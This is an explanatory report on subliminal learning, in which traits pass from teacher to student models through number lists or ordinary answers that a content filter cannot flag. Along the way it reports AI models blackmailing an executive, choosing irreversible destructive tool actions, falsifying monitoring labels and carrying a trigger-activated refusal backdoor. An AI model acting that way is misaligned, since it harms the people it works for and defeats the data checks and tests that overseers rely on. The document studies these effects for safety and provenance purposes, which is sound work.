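# Tracking which AI model produced training data when the data shows no sign of the traits it passes on

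## Training on another model's output, and the meaning of provenance and lineage

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other language models wrote. The model that writes the text is the *teacher*, the model that trains on it is the *student*, and training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs is *distillation*. The *provenance* of such text is which model produced it, how, and under whose control. Developers have long had legal reasons to track provenance, because of licences and copyright, and research since 2025 has added a safety reason. A student can sometimes pick up a behaviour from its teacher through text that has no visible connection to that behaviour, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. A developer who only reads the text may therefore miss the risk.

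*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a teacher model continues lists of numbers and a student model trains on the continuations. The paper illustrates this kind of data with the prompt "Continue this sequence: 145, 267, 389" and the answer "412, 533, 654".

A developer who reads the pair can see that the answer has a sensible format, three-digit numbers separated by commas, but does not continue the pattern. The prompt climbs in steps of 122, so the next numbers should be 511, 633 and 755, but the answer starts at 412 and climbs in steps of 121. The teacher may have made an arithmetic mistake, or it may have treated the task as a request for any numbers at all. The second possibility is closer to the experiments, where the prompts ask for random numbers. Nothing in the pair relates to animals, politics or honesty.

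Suppose the developer also knows that a model wrote the line under a system prompt (instructions given before any user's message) telling it to love owls. The line itself doesn't show this, since an ordinary copy of the same model could have produced the same three numbers. But the developer can now query that model, find out who tuned it and on what data, check whether it and the student derive from the same original model, and remove every other line it wrote if a problem appears later.

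### From pretraining to distillation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a model into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to improve its predictions. The resulting *base model* has broad knowledge and produces fluent language but does not reliably answer requests.

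Post-training then refines the base model. One common method is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples, typically a prompt and the answer the developers want. If the opening example is in the set, training shifts the weights so that "412" becomes slightly more probable after that prompt, "533" slightly more probable after "412", and so on. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

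In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student is trained on the text of the answers alone, through supervised fine-tuning. A developer with full access to the teacher can also pass on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, so the student learns how close the teacher came to choosing other tokens. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities that correct it. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used this variant with several teachers for the smallest of the six open models documented in *K2-Horizon* (2026). In that case, a record of which model wrote the training text would list only the student and omit the teachers.

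Two models *share a base* when developers tuned both from the same pretrained weights. A similar design is not enough. The K2 Team took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Qwen3, a model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, but pretrained them from fresh weights, so these K2-Horizon models do not share a base with the Qwen3 models of the same shape. In contrast, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that its developers built an earlier model, Alice AI LLM 235B Base, by continuing the pretraining of Qwen3-235B, so its weights descend directly from Alibaba's.

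In experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher and student often have identical weights until the student's training begins. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which the teacher is a reference model with a system prompt added, and the student starts as a copy of the same reference model. A control student is trained the same way on text from the reference model without the system prompt, so any difference between the two students comes from the teacher's system prompt.

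Many of these experiments do not retrain all of the student's weights. They use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a common and cheap way of tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues give the formula. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and d̃ columns, the tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d̃ columns, and the user picks α to set the size of the change. The number r is the *rank*, and it is far smaller than d or d̃. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million weights, a rank of 8 leaves 65,536 numbers to train, less than half of one per cent. The small rank also restricts the kind of change that is possible, because BA can alter the original matrix only along r independent directions.

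### How much training data models now write

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines *synthetic data* as data generated by a language model and then used to train that model or another one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes the output of other algorithms and simulations. The use of synthetic data is best established in post-training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) says it succeeded there because developers often need a lot of data for a narrow purpose, and human annotators are slow or expensive.

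Some developers now use other models' output in pretraining too. The K2 Team pretrained four of its models on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic. Part of the synthetic text came from giving some 250 million mathematics problems to two other developers' models to solve. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote 800 billion tokens of solutions and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote 424 billion. The team threw out solutions that exceeded a length limit or contained stray control markers. It did not check solutions against reference answers, arguing that one with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. Each finished document contains a problem, a chain of reasoning and an answer, with the chat formatting removed. Nothing in that format identifies the model that wrote it, and outsiders know which two models were used because the K2 Team named them.

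Some model-written text gets into training sets without anyone commissioning it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent. That includes pages written by a person and edited by a model. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. A developer who trains on a fresh web crawl is therefore training on the output of an unknown number of models, and in most cases there is no record of which ones.

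### Misaligned teachers

Owls are convenient for experiments because a preference for them is harmless, easy to train into a model, and easy to measure. Nief and colleagues give a student model 50 different prompts, collect 100 answers to each, and count how often owls come up.

The worry concerns *misalignment*. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts an AI system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. Its examples include a model that misunderstands the situation and tells you to walk to the car wash, and a model that lies to you to serve some deeper goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, reserves the word for systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. An unwanted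 fondness for owls is a trivial case of misalignment under the CSIS definition, but probably does not count under the stricter one.

Anthropic (2026) looked for serious misconduct in simulations with frontier models from six developers, including its own. It distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model goes along with a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where the model acts on motives of its own. Its summary lists behaviours such as sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels that a monitoring system relies on. The researchers designed these controlled settings to bring out such conduct, so the results are poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

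A teacher that tends to falsify monitoring labels is a worse problem than one that loves owls, partly because the behaviour does damage and partly because it is much harder to notice in a student. A developer can check for a love of owls by asking the student for its favourite animal. A tendency to falsify labels would appear only when the student has labels to write and something to gain by getting them wrong, so tests that never create that situation would miss it. If such a teacher continued "145, 267, 389" with "412, 533, 654", the line would look no different. Experiments would have to determine whether the tendency could pass to a student through lines like that one.

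### Provenance, lineage, attribution and filtering

Writers on training data use several terms that are easy to run together, and the number example helps to separate them.

*Provenance* concerns who or what made a line of training data. In the experiments of Nief and colleagues, a reasonable answer would be that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the line in reply to a request for more numbers, under a system prompt about loving some animal, and that the output then went through a format check. Giving only the model's name would be accurate but would omit the animal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats provenance as a broad record of origin, ownership and custody, which also covers the rights attached to the data and whether anyone can trust it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026)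 notes that business deployments frequently require clarity about data provenance and licensing, but Darapaneni and colleagues describe the provenance of the corpora behind large models as thinly documented in most cases.

*Lineage* here means the chain of models and datasets that leads to a line of training data. This combines two senses of the word. Darapaneni and colleagues use it for the part of provenance that traces a piece of data through its sources and transformations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models, meaning a chain in which each model produces the data that trains the next. The lineage of "412, 533, 654" includes the teacher, the teacher's base model, and the base model's pretraining corpus, some of which older models may have written.

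A model in such a chain can be linked to an earlier one through its weights or through its training data, and "derived from Qwen" could mean either. Alice AI LLM 235B Base is linked to Qwen through its weights. The K2-Horizon models that trained on Qwen3-32B's mathematics solutions are linked to Qwen only through their data. Vo and colleagues build chains in which each new student is a fresh copy of the same base, trained on the previous model's output. The student therefore inherits none of the previous model's tuned weights. They point out that a chain can also form by accident outside the laboratory, since web crawls now pick up so much model-written text.

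*Data attribution* starts from a finished model and works backwards. If a student trained on 10,000 lines of numbers and now names the owl as its favourite animal, attribution asks which of the lines are responsible. The word invites confusion, because the W3C's PROV standard for describing provenance has a relation, *wasAttributedTo*, that links data to its maker; in the terms used here that is provenance. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain attribution through the leave-one-out test: remove one training example, retrain the model without it, and see what changes. That takes one retraining for every example, which is hopeless for a large model. *Influence functions* estimate the result from a single trained model, with a score for each pair of a training example z and a test case z′:

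I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures the model's prediction error on an example. Its gradient ∇L is the rate at which that error changes with each weight, and the Hessian H is the curvature of the average loss around the trained weights. A high score means that, after correcting for this curvature, training on z and z′ would move the weights in similar directions, so the model would predict z′ less well if it had not been trained on z.

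Sindlinger and colleagues describe the method's weaknesses before testing it. The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but language models rarely train for that long. The results of the leave-one-out test vary with the randomness of retraining, and the test can miss effects that come from a group of examples acting together. This last weakness matters most for the number data. Any one line of three numbers could probably be removed without visibly changing the student, and if something in the dataset transmits the preference for owls, many lines may do so jointly. Sindlinger and colleagues restrict their tests to properties that a filter can isolate and that particular examples carry. A preference for owls in a file of numbers fails the first condition because there are no lines about owls to set aside.

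*Content filtering* removes training examples based only on their text. Developers use it to remove duplicates, harmful material and dangerous knowledge, and they also apply it to model-written answers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* calls it a natural strategy to drop the fine-tuning examples that show an undesirable property. The filter of Nief and colleagues accepts only three-digit numbers and the separators between them, so "412, 533, 654" passes regardless of who or what wrote it. Detectors of AI-generated text are a partial exception because they use the text to guess its origin, but the guess is usually only that some model wrote it, not which model or under what instructions. A developer who wanted to drop the number sequence because of its author would need a rule that refers to the author and a record of who or what the author was.

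## Traits passed through unrelated data between models with the same base

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) that a trait can pass from a teacher model to a student model through lists of numbers. They found the effect when both models came from the same base, but mostly not when the bases differed. Other groups have since repeated the experiment on open models and partly explained the effect, but they disagree about how robust it is.

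### The number-sequence experiment

Most versions follow the steps that Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, and Nief and colleagues describe in nearly the same terms:

1. The researchers give a copy of some reference model a trait, usually with a system prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." This copy is the teacher.
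2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the reference model, the student, trains on the surviving lists. It never sees the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings, and compare its answers with those of the reference model or a control student.

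According to Vo and colleagues, the filter in the original experiments removed 23 to 38 per cent of the lists. Cloud's team drew 10,000 examples from the remainder so that every student trained on the same amount of data. Students based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reliably picked up the teacher's preference, but those based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for only some animals. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment instead of an animal preference.

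Students still came to prefer cats after Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to remove any coded references to cats from the lists, such as the number 9 for a cat's nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, they had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the already filtered lists and reject any that it could connect with cats, including those with numbers that spell "cat" in character codes or match the hours a cat sleeps.

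In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to make a teacher model misaligned and had it write only number sequences. After ordinary fine-tuning on those sequences, 29.55 per cent of the student model's valid answers were misaligned.

### Why a shared base matters

A much smaller experiment makes the cause easier to see. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, rebuilt a test from Cloud's team that uses a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher trains on digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts with the same random weights as the teacher and learns to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without ever seeing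 a digit. Across 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls the extra outputs "ghost" outputs and notes that nothing trains them directly in the teacher. They change only because they share the network's inner layers with the digit outputs.

Some algebra shows why this works. Let teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and let D be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. Take any input unrelated to the trait, such as a noise image or a list of numbers. Let J be the matrix of output sensitivities at θ₀, so that the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when weight j changes. If D is small, the teacher's outputs on this input have moved by about JD. The student is still at θ₀, so JD is also the gap between its outputs and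 the teacher's. One small step of gradient descent to reduce that gap (strictly, half its squared length) moves the student's weights by

S = h JᵀJ D

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J and h is the step size. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the two changes:

D·S = h DᵀJᵀJ D = h |JD|²

A squared length is never negative, so the step can't move the student in a direction opposed to the teacher's, whatever the input was about.

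The student picks up the trait if the teacher acquired it through a small gradient step of its own. D then points in a direction that reduces the error on the trait, which in this case means strengthening the preference for owls. A student whose step has a positive dot product with D also reduces that error, even if none of its training examples mention owls.

An example is a network with one output and two weights, where J = (1, 2), D = (0.3, 0.1) and h = 0.1. The teacher's output has changed by JD = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The student's step is S = 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.10), and D·S = 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025, which equals 0.1 × 0.5². The student mostly changes its second weight, although the teacher mostly changed its first. If the student keeps training until its output matches the teacher's, its weights will have changed by (0.1, 0.2), which produces the same 0.5 change in output. The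 student therefore acquires only the part of D that affects the output. If D were (0.2, −0.1), JD would be zero and the student's weights wouldn't change.

The guarantee no longer holds when the two models start from different weights. Suppose the student's sensitivities are K instead of J, and call the gap between the two models' outputs g. The student's step is now S = h Kᵀg, so D·S = h (KD)·g. Nothing forces KD and g to have the same sign, so D·S can be negative. With K = (−2, 1) and the same gap of 0.5, the step is (−0.1, 0.05) and D·S is −0.025. The gap also now includes every other difference between the two models, most of which has nothing to do with the trait. And a given weight may do different jobs in the two networks, so moving the student along D may not give it the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument by treating the teacher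 as a random network. Such a network turns a bias into an arbitrary shift in the numbers, and only a student with the same wiring can recover the bias from that shift.

Without the guarantee, transfer can still happen but is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models from the open Pythia family. Among students that ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student, the median gain in that probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed.

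The derivation also covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora measured the overlap throughout training between each update and the direction that would improve digit recognition, which they used as the direction of the trait. The overlap was positive on about 78 per cent of steps but tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). When they removed the part of each update that pointed towards the trait, accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, so this weak but persistent overlap was enough to produce the whole effect. The student still copied the teacher's spare outputs just as well as before.

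Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that a student learns more as the teacher moves further from their common start, up to a point, and then learns less, because J no longer describes a teacher that has moved so far. Transfer also depends on which outputs the student copies. They swapped the labels for trousers and sandals in the teacher's training on clothing pictures, then let the student copy only the teacher's outputs on digits. Convolutional networks passed on almost none of the error, a narrow fully connected network passed on about 41 per cent of it, and quantum circuits passed on nearly all of it. A shared base therefore makes transfer possible, but the amount can still be close to zero.

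### What in the numbers carries the trait

Researchers have proposed several carriers of the signal. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced it to *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different biases would write different next tokens. A teacher biased toward owls and one biased toward cats would write the same digit at most positions and different digits at a few. Nief and colleagues report that hiding those few positions from the student during training removes the effect.

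Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed *entangled tokens* as an explanation. A language model computes the probabilities of many thousands of tokens from an internal vector with far fewer dimensions, so it can't adjust each one independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087", and training on "087" may then raise "owl" again. The evidence against this as the main explanation is fairly strong. Schrodi and colleagues kept the entangled tokens out of the training data and the preference still passed. Blank and colleagues report that a student trained on numbers from a model that prefers cats never answers "cat" when asked for its *least* favourite animal, which a higher probability for the word alone would not explain.

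Tang and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that some numbers become more common. They counted how often the biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built fake lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, ignoring the prompt and the rest of the list. The fake lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four models from another open family, OLMo. In larger chat models, Cloud's team and Schrodi's had found that shuffling the numbers across answers sharply weakened the effect. What carries the trait therefore probably varies between models, and a developer could not rely on one test to find it.

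Whatever the carrier is, each example contributes very little, which is why reading examples one at a time is a poor check. Liu and colleagues define the *preference gap* of an answer as its log probability under the biased system prompt minus its average log probability under neutral ones. If the probability that a teacher writes a certain list is 0.0012 with the owl prompt and 0.0010 without it, the gap is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. A single list may have a negative gap, but the average over the teacher's own answers can't be negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Across individual examples, the gap correlated only weakly (between 0.05 and 0.27) with the effect of one training step. When the researchers sorted the examples into ten bins by gap and trained a student on each bin, the gap's correlation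 with the student's movement after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85.

Hu and colleagues show that the teacher's prompt is, in principle, recoverable from the data. If every possible system prompt were scored by how well the reference model predicts the dataset when given that prompt, the prompt that produced the data would score best on average, and under mild conditions no other prompt would tie with it. Nobody can try every prompt, so they built a search method, SALVE, which first tunes a string of artificial tokens to fit the data and then prompts the model to put that string into words. On number lists from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the prompt recovered by SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while those recovered by seven standard prompt-search methods never did.

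The number lists therefore do contain a sign of the trait, but it shows up only when comparing the lists with a particular model's probabilities. The researchers knew which model to use in these experiments, but a developer with an unlabelled file would have to guess.

### Unsafe behaviour that survived cleaning

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied the transfer of actions rather than preferences, using agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right answer, until it tended to delete things. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns covering words like "delete",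 "purge" and "wipe". In a typical remaining plan, the agent records the results of a load test with a report tool.

A fresh copy of Llama was trained on the remaining data and then given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, with both destructive and mild tools available. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

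The teacher's habit doesn't explain all of that gap. The researchers trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, and its student still reached 6.9 per cent. They attribute this to short, abrupt plans, which teach a student to commit to one action at once, and sometimes that action is destructive. A second test let the agent look around before acting and ran its tool calls in a simulated environment. In that test, 33.9 per cent of the biased student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control student and 6.4 per cent for the original model.

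The size of the effect is very uncertain. The condition that averaged 35.5 per cent gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent in its three training runs. The students inherited a default towards destructive actions in unclear cases, but they mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. In nearly every condition, they acted destructively on no more than 3 per cent of the tasks that forbade it.

A second model, asked to flag any hint of destructive intent, removed one plan out of 1,200, and students trained on the rest were no safer. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the trait. They suggest the first filter may have been responsible, because it removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans but at most 3 in 400 of those from the control teachers. The remaining set of prompts might then carry information that no single plan does, although larger models passed on the habit even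 when the filter kept most of the data. A developer would see nothing wrong with the cleaned file alone, but the rejection rate would be a good reason to look at the teacher, since a model that brings up deletion in half of its plans for harmless tasks is behaving oddly.

### Whether the effect is an artifact of LoRA

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. In their tests, the effect grew stronger and then weaker as the LoRA rank rose, and the rank where it peaked depended on the animal. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not pass at any rank. When they trained all of the student's weights, the effect disappeared.

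The transfer also depended on the system prompt. The Qwen students trained under Qwen's default prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. The table gives the percentage of answers that named a wolf after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The untuned model named a wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers.

| LoRA rank | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a prompt naming ChatGPT |
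|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 15.5 |

At rank 32, the wolf appears in half of the answers with the matching prompt and in about one in eight with an empty prompt. The values in the ChatGPT column hardly change with rank, so they probably come mostly from the prompt rather than the training. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect remained when the trained adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and that it nearly vanished when the adapter was active everywhere else.

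All this makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to transmit a trait on purpose, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to avoid one. Dependence on context can also make the effect stronger. Students trained and tested under the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf 97.9 per cent of the time at rank 8. A developer who tests a student under one prompt and deploys it under another could miss the trait entirely. Vo and colleagues found that students that stopped mentioning owls under an empty prompt still carried the owl trait in their internal activations.

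Blank and colleagues also found that the effect disappears under full fine-tuning, but they see low rank as part of the mechanism. They explain the effect with *steering vectors*. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and adding a fixed vector to them can push the model towards a behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that the cat prompt makes to the teacher's activations. Removing that vector from the teacher while keeping the cat prompt stopped the numbers it generated from transmitting the preference, and adding the vector to a model without the prompt made that model's numbers transmit it. Fine-tuning gave the student a closely aligned vector of its own, and undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the effect.

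On this view, the cat vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly shifts its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes the mentions of cats but not the shifts in the numbers. The student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers, and so it also picks up the love of cats. Students tend to learn the vector under low-rank training, but only weakly and inconsistently under full fine-tuning.

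If this account is right, animals whose vector fails to steer the model directly should not pass through numbers either. Blank and colleagues checked this with 16 animals. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer Qwen at all, and a preference for any of these four did not pass through numbers. Across all 16, steering success and transfer success had a correlation of 0.75. However, the researchers acknowledge that adding the vector to Qwen does not reproduce the student's full preference, so the vector does not explain everything.

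Neither an adaptive optimiser nor LoRA seems to be strictly necessary for transfer. Blank and colleagues concluded that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the update of each weight, because under plain gradient descent a few LoRA weights with very large gradients obscure the signal. Nief and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent after adjusting the settings, but Blank and colleagues could not replicate this. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia with both plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning. Their result shows that full fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer, but their model has only 160 million parameters and no chat training, so it does not show that fully fine-tuned commercial models are at risk.

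Hu and colleagues give another reason not to trust negative results. Their search recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that had produced no subliminal learning in the student. When they changed the student's training, by adding meaningless tokens to its system prompt or by tuning only the table that turns tokens into vectors, models that had shown no effect began to show one. In such cases the dataset had carried the trait, but the usual training had not passed it to the student. Some of the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Its method is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether low rank explains these results. Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it would still affect a lot of real training, because commercial tuning services often use LoRA.

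### Which traits pass, and which appear instead

Some traits pass much more easily than others. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two hidden properties in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained some teachers on the questions of a science benchmark and gave others a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In this case, the backdoor made teachers refuse any request that contained certain words. The backdoored teachers refused 99 to 100 per cent of triggered requests, but students trained on text sampled from them refused about 1 per cent, roughly the same as the original models.

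This is likely because a backdoor doesn't change the teacher's behaviour when the trigger is absent, so ordinary text carries no trace of it. Dang and colleagues similarly found that when they trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, its students didn't inherit the habit, though that teacher had learned it less firmly. But the backdoor did pass on when Mansurov and colleagues had students copy the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With ordinary instructions as prompts, triggered refusals reached 85.5 per cent in one student, Google's Gemma-4B, which had never seen a backdoor example. So a developer needs to know how the student learned from the teacher as well as which teacher it was.

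Benchmark knowledge did pass through number sequences, but the evidence is uneven. Part of any gain could come from training on number sequences even when the teacher is clean, and Mansurov and colleagues checked this for only one student, a smaller Qwen model that does not share the teacher's weights. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this student scored 56.3 per cent after training on the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers and 47.4 per cent after training on the clean teacher's. On the harder GPQA Diamond, it scored 29.8 and 28.3 per cent, a difference of three questions out of 198.

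A student may also end up with a different trait from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) prompted teachers to love one of 30 colours, cities or animals and trained students from the same checkpoint on their outputs. They measured how much each of the 30 possible answers gained by taking the average logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability before. An answer that rises from 10 to 20 per cent gains ln 2, or 0.69, and so does one that rises from 1 to 2 per cent. A teacher prompted to love emerald could raise "green" by more than "emerald" in its student.

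In 75.3 per cent of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 56.4 per cent, the answer that overtook it came from the same group, such as the same family of hues. The teacher's trait still came first far more often than the one time in thirty expected by chance. But a developer who tests the student of an emerald-preferring teacher only for emerald could easily conclude that nothing had passed. Nief and colleagues had the same problem because their scoring counted only exact matches. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves often named the wolverine, and students of one that preferred dragonflies often chose bees.

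## Traits passed between different model families after filtering

Training on answers from another company's model may not prevent traits from passing to the student, even though subliminal learning mostly needs a shared base model. Experiments in 2026 found that traits can pass through ordinary answers between models with different starting weights, and that deleting the examples most closely related to a trait may not stop it. Developers usually distil from such answers, which can run to several paragraphs and carry far more of the teacher's manner than a short list of numbers. In one test, however, political censorship did not transfer.

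### Google DeepMind's teacher swap

In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but no later training stage, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The resulting models performed much like the production models on a range of safety tests. Filtering the fine-tuning data nonetheless did little to remove a bad habit. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published an informal study of why filtering might work poorly.

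After fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash has three traits that Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lacks. The first is date confusion, where Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents dated 2026. The researchers counted how often this happened over 800 prompts. The second is blackmail, which they measured with a modified Anthropic test that they call highly contrived. In it, an AI agent reading a company's email finds evidence of an executive's affair, which it could use as leverage. The third is negative emotion, which they tested by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong. Another model then rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

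To find out where the traits came from, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, which they drew at random from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The first set was the answers already in that data, written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other sets.

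Flash showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on Olmo's data. The answers from Kimi and GLM gave a similar result. Since the prompts were identical, the answers must have made the difference. Flash's scores broadly rose and fell with its teachers', but it showed less date confusion and more blackmail than they did.

Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual ones, and which model answered them made little difference. After both were trained on Olmo's data, Flash was still clearly more negative than Olmo's own base model, so part of this trait probably comes from pretraining.

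The researchers then mixed answers from Gemini and from Olmo's data. With random mixtures, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, but a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail. They also mixed answers by topic. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and the table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

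| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion in Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo's data | Appears |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's data | Little change from Olmo's data alone |
| Olmo's data | Gemini | Disappears |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Little change from Gemini's answers alone |

The last two rows contain the same 9,266 Gemini answers. The model that sorted the examples labeled none of these answers as mentioning a date, yet they were enough to make Flash doubt the date. The trait went away only when the student also saw 734 examples of another model handling dates. A content filter can remove Gemini's answers about dates, but it can't add examples from another model.

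The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 prompts where either answer involved roleplay. They think that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that Flash learns this tendency from the roleplay answers. Blackmail was also much easier to change than date confusion. Almost every topic they tried affected it, including only 89 prompts from a safety dataset where at least one of the two answers was a refusal. Using Gemini's answers for those 89 and Olmo's data for the rest increased blackmail.

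The blackmail result is harder to interpret because a model can avoid blackmail by failing to notice the opportunity. Olmo almost never noticed it. Flash trained on Olmo's data noticed it only slightly less often than the other versions of Flash but was the least likely to act on it, so failing to notice does not explain most of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, but they come from the same developer and may have more in common than models from two different companies would.

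### A replication with open models

An independent researcher repeated the experiment with open models from different companies. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts drawn in the same proportions as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and the students trained on the answers with LoRA. For one teacher, generating the answers cost about $3 and training the student cost about $30.

Google's Gemma 4 31B blackmails in nearly every run of the Anthropic scenario when the agent's instructions conflict with the company's plans. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger chat model, blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (4.7 per cent). After training on Gemma's answers, it blackmailed in 116 of 450 runs (25.8 per cent). The rate was between 21 and 31 per cent in each of three training runs.

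The researcher then searched for roleplay prompts and found 844, or 4.2 per cent of the total. Deleting them left the blackmail rate at 26.2 per cent. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed in 2 per cent of runs, reduced the rate to 8.7 per cent. This agrees with the Gemini result, although here the swap did not remove the trait entirely. The other 19,156 answers still came from Gemma, and the student still blackmailed more often than it had before training and more often than Qwen did.

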